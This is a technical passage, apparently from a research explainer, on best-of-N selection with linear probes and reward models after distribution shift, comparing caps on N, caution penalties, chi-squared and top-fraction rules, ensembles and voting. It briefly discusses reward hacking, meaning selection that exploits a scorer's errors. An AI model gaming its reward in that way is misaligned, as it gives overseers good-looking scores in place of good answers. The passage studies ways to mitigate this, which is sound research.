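In the simplest version, the second term pushes the model to give the preferred answer a high probability. The constant α sets the balance between the two terms. The table gives accuracy on preference pairs for models built on Gemma-2B, first with 40,000 training pairs and then with 400,000. The training pairs came from Unified-Feedback, and the other two datasets have different prompts and answers.

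| Reward model | Unified-Feedback | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier on frozen features | 63.9 → 63.8 | 68.6 → 66.4 | 68.2 → 69.5 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 68.8 → 72.1 | 70.3 → 73.4 | 69.1 → 71.2 |
| Ensemble of three | 69.9 → 72.8 | 72.2 → 76.8 | 71.1 → 73.7 |
| GRM, simplest version | 71.5 → 73.2 | 78.7 → 79.8 | 73.0 → 73.4 |

When trained on a tenth of the data, GRM did better on both unfamiliar datasets than ordinary fine-tuning did with all of it. These are the developers' own results from 2024, on a small model. With the full data, the ensemble did slightly better than GRM on MT-Bench.

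A probe can't distort the hidden states, so it doesn't need the text-generation loss. The frozen classifier, the model in the table most similar to a probe, scored lowest in every column. Ten times more data barely changed its accuracy on the training source, which suggests that its fixed features limited its accuracy. More labels from that source may therefore do little for a probe whose accuracy has already levelled off.

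A probe can be trained with an ordinary penalty on large weights. For the earlier two-feature probe, adding 0.1 times the sum of squared weights to the mean squared error shrinks the weight on the irrelevant feature from 0.5 to 0.045, but the weight on the useful one only from 1 to 0.91. In the worst deployment case, best-of-100 then raises the true reward by 2.44 instead of lowering it by 0.61. The penalty has the most effect on the weights of features that vary little in training, so it would also greatly reduce the weight on such a feature if it mattered.

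### Verifiers that guide revisions

Besides choosing among finished answers, a system can use the scorer to tell the generator which step looks wrong and ask for another attempt. Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2025) explain in *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* why this feedback breaks the usual guarantee. The revised answers may no longer resemble the training data, and repeated attempts give the verifier more chances to make a mistake. If a generator can't solve a problem and each faulty attempt has a 1% chance of acceptance, the verifier will accept a wrong answer within 100 independent attempts about 63% of the time.

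Balcan and colleagues define two goals for a verifier that checks reasoning step by step. A simple verifier has an error rate of at most ε on solutions drawn from the training distribution. On most problems, a trustable verifier must accept no faulty solution, wherever it comes from. The trustable verifier's guarantee protects against response shift and repeated attempts, but not against a change in the problems.

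The cost of the stronger goal depends on the data. Let H be the set of verifiers that the learner chooses from, and assume it contains a perfect one. To learn a simple verifier with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to have

(1/ε) × (log |H| + log(1/δ)) labelled solutions

With a million possible verifiers (|H| = 1,000,000), ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, that is about 1,700 examples. The number of examples needed for a trustable verifier also grows with log |H| if each problem has only a few correct solutions and the training data lists them all. If a problem has many correct solutions and the data includes only one, chosen at random, the number needed can grow in proportion to |H|.

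In that harder case, the learner accepts a solution only if every verifier consistent with the data accepts it, so it rejects some correct solutions. The paper gives a much better bound for infinite sets of verifiers where, for any two verifiers in the set, the set also contains one that accepts exactly the solutions both accept. Linear probes don't have this property, because the region that two linear thresholds both accept can have a corner, which no single threshold can reproduce.

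### Spending 500 new labels

Suppose a team has 10,000 labeled samples from an old generator and now uses a new one. If the samples are programs with tests, the team can label thousands of new ones automatically and retrain the probe on them. If people must grade each answer and the team can afford only 500 new labels, it is harder to decide how to correct the training.

If the reader model has changed, the team first runs the old answers through the new one. It then trains a domain classifier to distinguish old hidden states from new ones. Under the normal approximation, 10,000 weighted labels are equivalent to fewer than 500 new ones once d exceeds 1.73, or a classifier AUROC of about 0.89. At an AUROC of 0.92, full importance weighting would leave about 180 effective labels and could still fail if a cue had changed its meaning, so the team does better to start from the old probe and collect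 new labels.

It could spend 300 labels on training, with ten candidates for each of 30 prompts. Five would be random and five would come from the old probe's highest scores among 100 candidates. For choosing further labels, Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, recommend pairs whose order is still in doubt. Their simpler method picks the pair with the largest value of

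uncertainty of the score difference − size of the estimated difference

A pair with a difference of 2.0 and an uncertainty of 1.5 scores −0.5, while one with a difference of 0.1 and an uncertainty of 0.4 scores 0.3. The second pair is more useful to label because the order of the first is already clear. But the rule relies on the probe's own uncertainty, and a probe with a reversed cue can be wrong while its uncertainty is low, which the labels collected at random guard against.

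Three hundred labels can't determine 4,096 weights, so the team should not fit a new probe from nothing. It can instead minimise

loss on new labels + λ × (squared distance between the new and old weights)

The probe then keeps its old weights in directions about which the new labels give no information. The team chooses λ by cross-validation, leaving out some of the 30 prompts at a time. If the best λ is very small, the old weights are probably misleading.

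The team uses the last 200 labels to compare the retrained probe with the original on 100 other prompts. They label the answer that each probe picks, and need only one label when both pick the same answer. Suppose exactly one of the two picks is correct on 30 prompts. The difference in accuracy then has a standard error of about 5.5 percentage points. If the retrained probe is correct on 22 of those 30, its lead of 14 points is unlikely to be chance. If it is correct on only 17, its lead is 4 points, and the team can't tell whether retraining helped.

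## How can the selection rule limit the damage?

A developer who can't retrain the probe can still change how the software uses the scores. The software can draw fewer candidates, lower the scores of unfamiliar ones, or limit how strongly selection can favour any answer. It can also combine the scores with votes, or use them only to decide which candidates to test.

### Capping N and raising β

The simplest remedy is to measure accuracy at each N on labelled prompts and stop at the peak. The right cap depends on both the generator and the problems, so the developer has to measure it again after a shift. In the three-group model, suppose a developer tunes N under the conditions in the first row and then keeps N = 16:

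| Conditions | Correct | Overrated | Success at N = 16 | Best N | Success at best N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 30% | 0.1% | 98% | 16 | 98% |
| New generator with more overrated answers | 30% | 2% | 72% | 8 | 81% |
| Harder problems | 5% | 0.1% | 55% | 77 | 91% |

The old cap is too high for the new generator and far too low for the harder problems. The bound that Huang and colleagues prove for best-of-N has the same two tendencies. If logarithmic factors are ignored, the N that balances its terms is proportional to

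(coverage / root-mean-square error)^(2/3)

Doubling the probe's root-mean-square error lowers this N by 37%. Multiplying coverage by eight, which means good answers have become much rarer, quadruples N. A distribution shift can do both at once, so a developer can't safely guess whether to raise or lower the cap.

Raising β in softmax reweighting lets lower-scoring candidates win more often. Suppose 1% of answers are wrong but score 1.0, 30% are correct, and the rest are wrong and score 0.2. With many samples, best-of-N nearly always fails, while softmax reweighting settles at these success rates:

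| Score of correct answers | β = 0.1 | β = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 92% | 79% |
| 0.6 | 35% | 58% |

The larger β helps when the overrated answers outscore the correct ones by a wide margin and hurts when the margin is narrow. A shift can change that margin. It can also rescale all the scores, which changes the effect of β even if the ranking stays the same.

*Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* handles differences in score scale by replacing each score with the share of the generator's answers to the same prompt that would score lower. On any task, a value of 0.9 then means that an answer scores higher than 90% of the generator's answers to that prompt, so a setting means the same thing across tasks. The conversion keeps the answers in the same order, so it doesn't correct mistakes in the ranking.

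### Penalising unfamiliar answers

Pessimism lowers a candidate's score when the score is uncertain. *From Curiosity to Caution* applies it to reward models with a method called caution. The name reverses an idea from reinforcement learning, where a "curious" agent earns a bonus for reaching situations that a network predicts badly, because bad predictions suggest something new. Caution turns that bonus into a penalty:

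1. Freeze the reward model and use its hidden state at one layer, the tenth in the main experiments, as a target.
2. Sample ordinary answers from the generator and train a small network, the predictor, to reproduce the target. This step needs prompts but no labels.
3. For each new candidate, measure the squared distance between the predicted and actual hidden states.
4. Subtract λ times this error from the reward model's score, and return the candidate with the highest result.

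Suppose three candidates have the following scores and errors, each rescaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 over a separate set of answers:

| Candidate | Score | Prediction error | Score − 0.5 × error | Score − 4 × error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.25 | −4.0 |
| B | 1.6 | −0.5 | **1.85** | 3.6 |
| C | 0.2 | −1.0 | 0.70 | **4.2** |

Without a penalty, the rule selects A. With a small penalty, it selects B, which scores almost as well and looks much more ordinary. With a large penalty, it selects C, the most ordinary candidate, despite its low score.

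The paper's formula subtracts λ times the error from the full score, but its experiments seem to use a weighted mix of the two, because the reward model has no effect in them when λ = 1. In such a mix, λ = 0.8 gives the error four times the weight of the score, as in the last column.

### Results on three benchmarks

The researchers drew up to 512 answers per problem from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and scored them with a small reward model from the OpenAssistant project. They trained the predictor only on answers to GSM8K training problems. MATH-500 therefore tests harder mathematics, and BigBench-Hard tests mostly different kinds of reasoning. The table gives the highest accuracy at any N, followed by the accuracy at N = 512:

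| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 79.3 → 71.5 | 11.5 → 8.5 | 17.3 → 1.7 |
| Reward model with penalty | 82.6 → 81.1 | 12.3 → 10.1 | 18.5 → 11.0 |
| Penalty alone | 81.3 → 80.3 | 13.6 → 11.9 | 22.9 → 22.1 |

On GSM8K, the penalty raised peak accuracy by 3.3 percentage points and accuracy at N = 512 by 9.6 points. Accuracy with the penalty still fell 1.5 points from its peak in the paper's table, although the text describes a steady rise with N. On BigBench-Hard, the combined score still lost 7.5 points, about half the reward model's loss.

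The penalty alone did best on both unfamiliar benchmarks, even though it contains no information about which answers are correct. It only favours answers that resemble the generator's usual GSM8K answers. The paper attributes this result to the reward model, which was so misleading on these problems that including it did harm.

Formatting probably accounts for part of the penalty's success. In one of their examples, the reward model's top choice among 1,000 answers was wrong, wordy and missing the required final-answer line. The penalty moved it to 996th place. In another, a short, correct answer in the required format rose from 976th place to first. The researchers also note that most answers to easier problems contain the right result but some break the format, and that the penalty filters those out. The paper doesn't report results for a selector that checks only length and format, like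 the one Kirin used as a baseline, so it's unclear how much of the gain requires a second network.

The predictor's design also affects the results. With λ = 0.8 and N = 512, caution reached 81.0% on GSM8K, compared with 74.9% when a random network's features replaced the reward model's. Performance can also suffer if the predictor predicts too well. The two versions with the lowest prediction error reached 78.4% and 80.2% at N = 512, while four simpler versions with about twice the error reached 81.3% to 82.2%. The researchers' explanation is that an accurate predictor also reproduces the features of unusual answers, so its error no longer identifies them.

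On GSM8K, λ between 0.6 and 0.8 worked best, but on the other two benchmarks λ = 1 beat the standard mix. Choosing λ, like choosing N and β, therefore requires labelled data from the new task. Caution also takes more compute than a cap on N, because each candidate must pass through the predictor as well as the reward model.

### What the theorem assumes

*From Curiosity to Caution* also proves that caution beats best-of-N in a linear setting close to the two-feature probe described earlier. The theorem assumes that:

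- candidates' features follow a normal distribution
- the true reward is a weighted sum of a few of the features
- the learned reward has the right weights on those features and may have any weights on the others
- the predictor's training examples vary only in the features that matter, so its error measures how far a candidate departs from zero in the irrelevant ones
- λ is large enough to outweigh the wrong weights.

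Under these assumptions, best-of-N loses the same fraction of the achievable gain at every N. With a cautious selection rule, the loss has an upper limit that doesn't depend on N, so it becomes a negligible fraction of the achievable gain as N grows.

In the two-feature example, the probe's weights are (1, 0.5), only the first feature matters, and the variances in deployment are 1 and 25. Best-of-100 gains 0.93 out of a possible 2.51. Subtracting half the absolute value of the second feature from the probe's score raises the gain to about 2.3. The proof assumes that the relevant and irrelevant features are independent, so it doesn't cover the case where their covariance was −3. The penalty still helps there, turning a loss of 0.61 into a gain of about 1.5.

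The assumption about the predictor's training data is the hardest to meet. In the theorem, the irrelevant features never vary in the predictor's training examples but vary among the candidates. In the experiments, the predictor learned from the generator's own answers, which would normally vary in both relevant and irrelevant features. If answers with a misleading feature are common in its training data, the predictor learns to reproduce the feature and the penalty disappears.

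A linear probe doesn't need a second network for this kind of penalty, because the developer can subtract the standard error described in the section "How can the shift be detected?" from each candidate's score. With the training data and weights of (1, 0.5) from that example, a candidate at (3, 0) scores 3.0 with a standard error of 0.09, while one at (0, 7) scores 3.5 with a standard error of 2.2. The penalized scores are 2.9 and 1.3, so the rule selects the first candidate.

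### Limiting how far selection can move

Other rules don't judge individual answers as familiar or unfamiliar. They instead limit how much more likely selection can make any answer than it was under the generator. Huang and colleagues do this by maximising

expected score − β × chi-squared divergence from the generator

The chi-squared divergence is half the average of (new probability / old probability − 1)² over the generator's answers. Because the ratio is squared, large increases in probability cost more than they do under the KL penalty behind softmax reweighting. The best distribution multiplies each answer's original probability by

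(score − c) / β, or by zero if the score is below c

The constant c makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the generator writes the three programs from the first section equally often, and they score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2. With β = 0.1, c is 0.65 and the multipliers are 2.5, 0.5 and 0, so the new probabilities are 83%, 17% and 0%.

For scores between 0 and 1, the multiplier can't exceed 1 + 1/β, which is 11 when β = 0.1. This cap replaces N in the earlier bound on the probe's error, so drawing more samples no longer weakens the guarantee. Under softmax reweighting with the same β, the multiplier can approach exp(10), or about 22,000, as N grows.

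To apply the rule, the software estimates c from the N candidates. It then uses rejection sampling, going through the candidates in random order, accepting each with probability proportional to its multiplier, and returning the first it accepts. The developer must choose β. In theory the best value is √(mean squared error / coverage), so if a shift quadruples the probe's mean squared error, β should double.

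Huang and colleagues compared the chi-squared rule with best-of-8,192 on answers from Phi-3-Mini, using four reward models and three benchmarks. With the weakest reward model on GSM8K, best-of-N lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to a single random answer, while the chi-squared rule raised it by 0.9%. The chi-squared rule was ahead in eight of the twelve combinations of reward model and benchmark, but this was the only one where its lead exceeded the two reported margins of error combined. The comparison also favours the chi-squared rule, because they used the best β for it but did not tune N for best-of-N.

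Sriraman and Block propose a simpler rule. Draw N candidates, keep the top N/M by score (rounded up) and return one of them at random. No answer can become more than about M times as likely as it was under the generator. Their upper limit on the loss has three terms:

- how much better answering would require multiplying probabilities by more than M
- M × the rate at which the probe orders two random answers wrongly
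- 1/N

The first two depend on M but not on N, and the last shrinks as N grows. The guarantee therefore improves with more samples, while the error term for best-of-N grows.

In the three-group model with 30% correct and 0.1% overrated answers, 1,000 candidates include one overrated answer on average. The choice of M then gives these results:

| M | Candidates kept | Chance of returning a correct answer |
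|---|---|---|
| 2 | 500 | 60% |
| 3 | 334 | 90% |
| 10 | 100 | 99% |
| 100 | 10 | 90% |
| 1,000 (best-of-N) | 1 | 37% |

If the problems become harder and only 1% of answers are correct, the rule with M = 10 succeeds 10% of the time, because the top 100 contain only about ten correct answers. With M = 100, it succeeds about 81% of the time. The rule solves the problem of increasing N, but choosing M after a shift requires new labelled data, as choosing the cap did.

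A developer can get the same distribution by drawing answers one at a time and stopping at the first whose score exceeds a threshold. For M = 10, the threshold is the 90th percentile of scores for the generator's answers, so this method returns a random answer from the top 10% and takes ten draws on average.

*Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* uses a related stopping rule to save compute. It draws one batch of answers, then draws a second only if the expected improvement in percentile is worth the extra computation and waiting time. Eight more draws raise the expected percentile by 39 points if the best answer so far is at the 50th percentile, but by only 3 points if it is at the 90th. The rule adapts N to each prompt, but it assumes the scores are accurate and doesn't test whether high-scoring answers are good.

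### Are these limits too cautious?

*From Curiosity to Caution* argues that the chi-squared rule is too conservative. The rule limits every rare answer in the same way, whether or not the reward model is likely to misjudge it. Some answers are rare because they are unusually good, and the rule gives those up along with the bad ones. The paper adds that the rule struggles to beat best-of-N with a well-chosen N. Adam Block co-wrote all three papers, so this is partly a criticism of his own earlier method.

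The chi-squared rule can be used without knowing which answers the reward model misjudges. Its guarantee requires only that the reward model's average error be small on the generator's ordinary answers, and Huang and colleagues prove that no method can achieve much higher expected reward in the worst case. Caution does better when the reward model's errors fall on answers that the predictor penalizes as unfamiliar. If an overrated answer looks ordinary, the predictor doesn't penalize it, but the chi-squared rule still limits how often selection can return it.

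Sriraman and Block raise a different objection, that the chi-squared rule can do much worse than theirs when the goal is win rate. But they expect plain best-of-N to remain the usual choice where developers can tune N, because the rule they propose also needs tuning and performs similarly.

### When the probe misjudges ordinary answers

The chi-squared and top-fraction rules keep the selected answers close to what the generator normally writes. This helps only if the probe ranks those ordinary answers well. In the earlier example, where the generator restarted to check its work, the probe gave its highest scores to answers without a restart, but only a third of those were correct.

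Answers without a restart make up 60% of this generator's output, so the top-fraction rule always returns one of them when M is above about 1.7, and it then succeeds 33% of the time. The best setting is M = 1, which ignores the probe and succeeds 50% of the time. Caution can't correct the ranking either if both restarting and not restarting are common in the predictor's training data. The developer has to detect such a failure with labels and then retrain the probe or stop using it.

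### Combining several probes

If a developer has trained several probes on resampled data, the selection rule can use their disagreement. Suppose three probes score two candidates:

| Candidate | Probe 1 | Probe 2 | Probe 3 | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.40 | **0.75** | 0.40 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.70 | **0.65** |

Selecting by the average score returns A, while selecting by the lowest score returns B, on which the probes agree. A compromise is to select by the average minus a multiple of the standard deviation.

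For linear probes, averaging the weighted sums gives the same result as using one probe with averaged weights. Averaging reduces noise from the training sample but, unlike the other two rules, can't respond to disagreement about a particular candidate. The other two rules have a weakness after a prompt shift. If one probe gives low scores to every answer to an unusual prompt, it supplies every candidate's lowest score and alone determines which candidate is chosen. Subtracting each probe's average score for the prompt before applying either rule prevents this.

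Most evidence on ensembles comes from reward models. In the earlier comparison by Yang and colleagues, an ensemble did better than a single fine-tuned model, but the test used pairs of answers rather than large-scale selection. *From Curiosity to Caution* cites a 2023 study by Eisenstein and colleagues, who found that ensembles reduce reward hacking (the selection of answers that exploit a scorer's mistakes) but don't eliminate it. The paper objects to ensembles mainly because training and running several large models takes a lot of compute. That objection hardly applies to linear probes. Ten probes on a 4,096-number hidden state need about 41,000 multiplications per candidate, while a 7-billion-parameter generator needs billions for each token. The more serious limit is that all the probes can rely on the same misleading cue, as described earlier.

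### Weighted voting

When many candidates end in the same short answer, the software can add up the scores for each answer and return the answer with the highest total. If all scores are equal, this is majority voting. A single overrated candidate has little influence because it adds only its own score to its answer's total.

Suppose 25% of candidates give the right answer to a question, with an average score of 0.8, and 40% give the same wrong answer, with an average score of 0.4. Per candidate drawn, the total score is 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20 for the right answer and 0.40 × 0.4 = 0.16 for the wrong one, so weighted voting returns the right answer, while majority voting returns the wrong one. Drawing more samples makes the weighted vote more stable, so its accuracy on this question doesn't rise and then fall.

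Adding the same constant to every score can change the winner under weighted voting, but not under best-of-N. If scores rise by 0.5 with a new generator, the ranking of candidates stays the same, but the totals become 0.325 and 0.36 and the wrong answer wins. The developer should therefore recalibrate the probe before using its scores as weights.

The probe also has to improve on voting alone, and the earlier results from Xi and colleagues and from Kirin suggest that this can be difficult. Programs and long proofs rarely match word for word, so voting on them requires a way to group equivalent answers, such as running the programs on the same inputs and comparing their outputs.

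### Using the probe to decide what to check

When tests or a stronger judge are available but take a lot of resources to run, a system can use the probe to select what to check and use the results of the check to make the final choice. A probe that detects hard problems, like the code probes of Campos and colleagues, can identify the prompts that need checking, even if it ranks answers to the same prompt badly.

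For each prompt, the software can test the highest-scoring candidates first and return the first one that passes. Suppose 30% of candidates are correct, 1% are overrated and the tests are always accurate. Best-of-100 succeeds only 37% of the time. Testing 100 candidates in order of score almost always succeeds and takes about two tests on average, because there is on average one overrated answer to reject before reaching a correct one. Testing in random order takes an average of 3.3 tests.

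With 1,000 candidates, about ten overrated answers come first, so finding a correct answer takes an average of 11 tests in score order, while random order still takes 3.3. As long as the software can keep testing, the probe's mistakes slow the search but don't reduce accuracy. If the software can run only five tests, checking the top five succeeds more than 99% of the time with 100 candidates but only 3% of the time with 1,000. Five random candidates would include a correct one 83% of the time. A developer who doesn't know how the probe behaves after a shift can reserve some tests for random candidates. Testing the five top-scoring candidates and five random ones succeeds more than 99% of the time with 100 candidates and 84% of the time with 1,000.

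A language-model judge offers weaker protection than a test suite, because it may misjudge the same answers as the probe. In the study by Rao and colleagues, language-model judges flagged far fewer false positives than human experts did. Before relying on a judge, the developer should measure how often it accepts the wrong answers that the probe scores highest, since those are the ones it will have to check.
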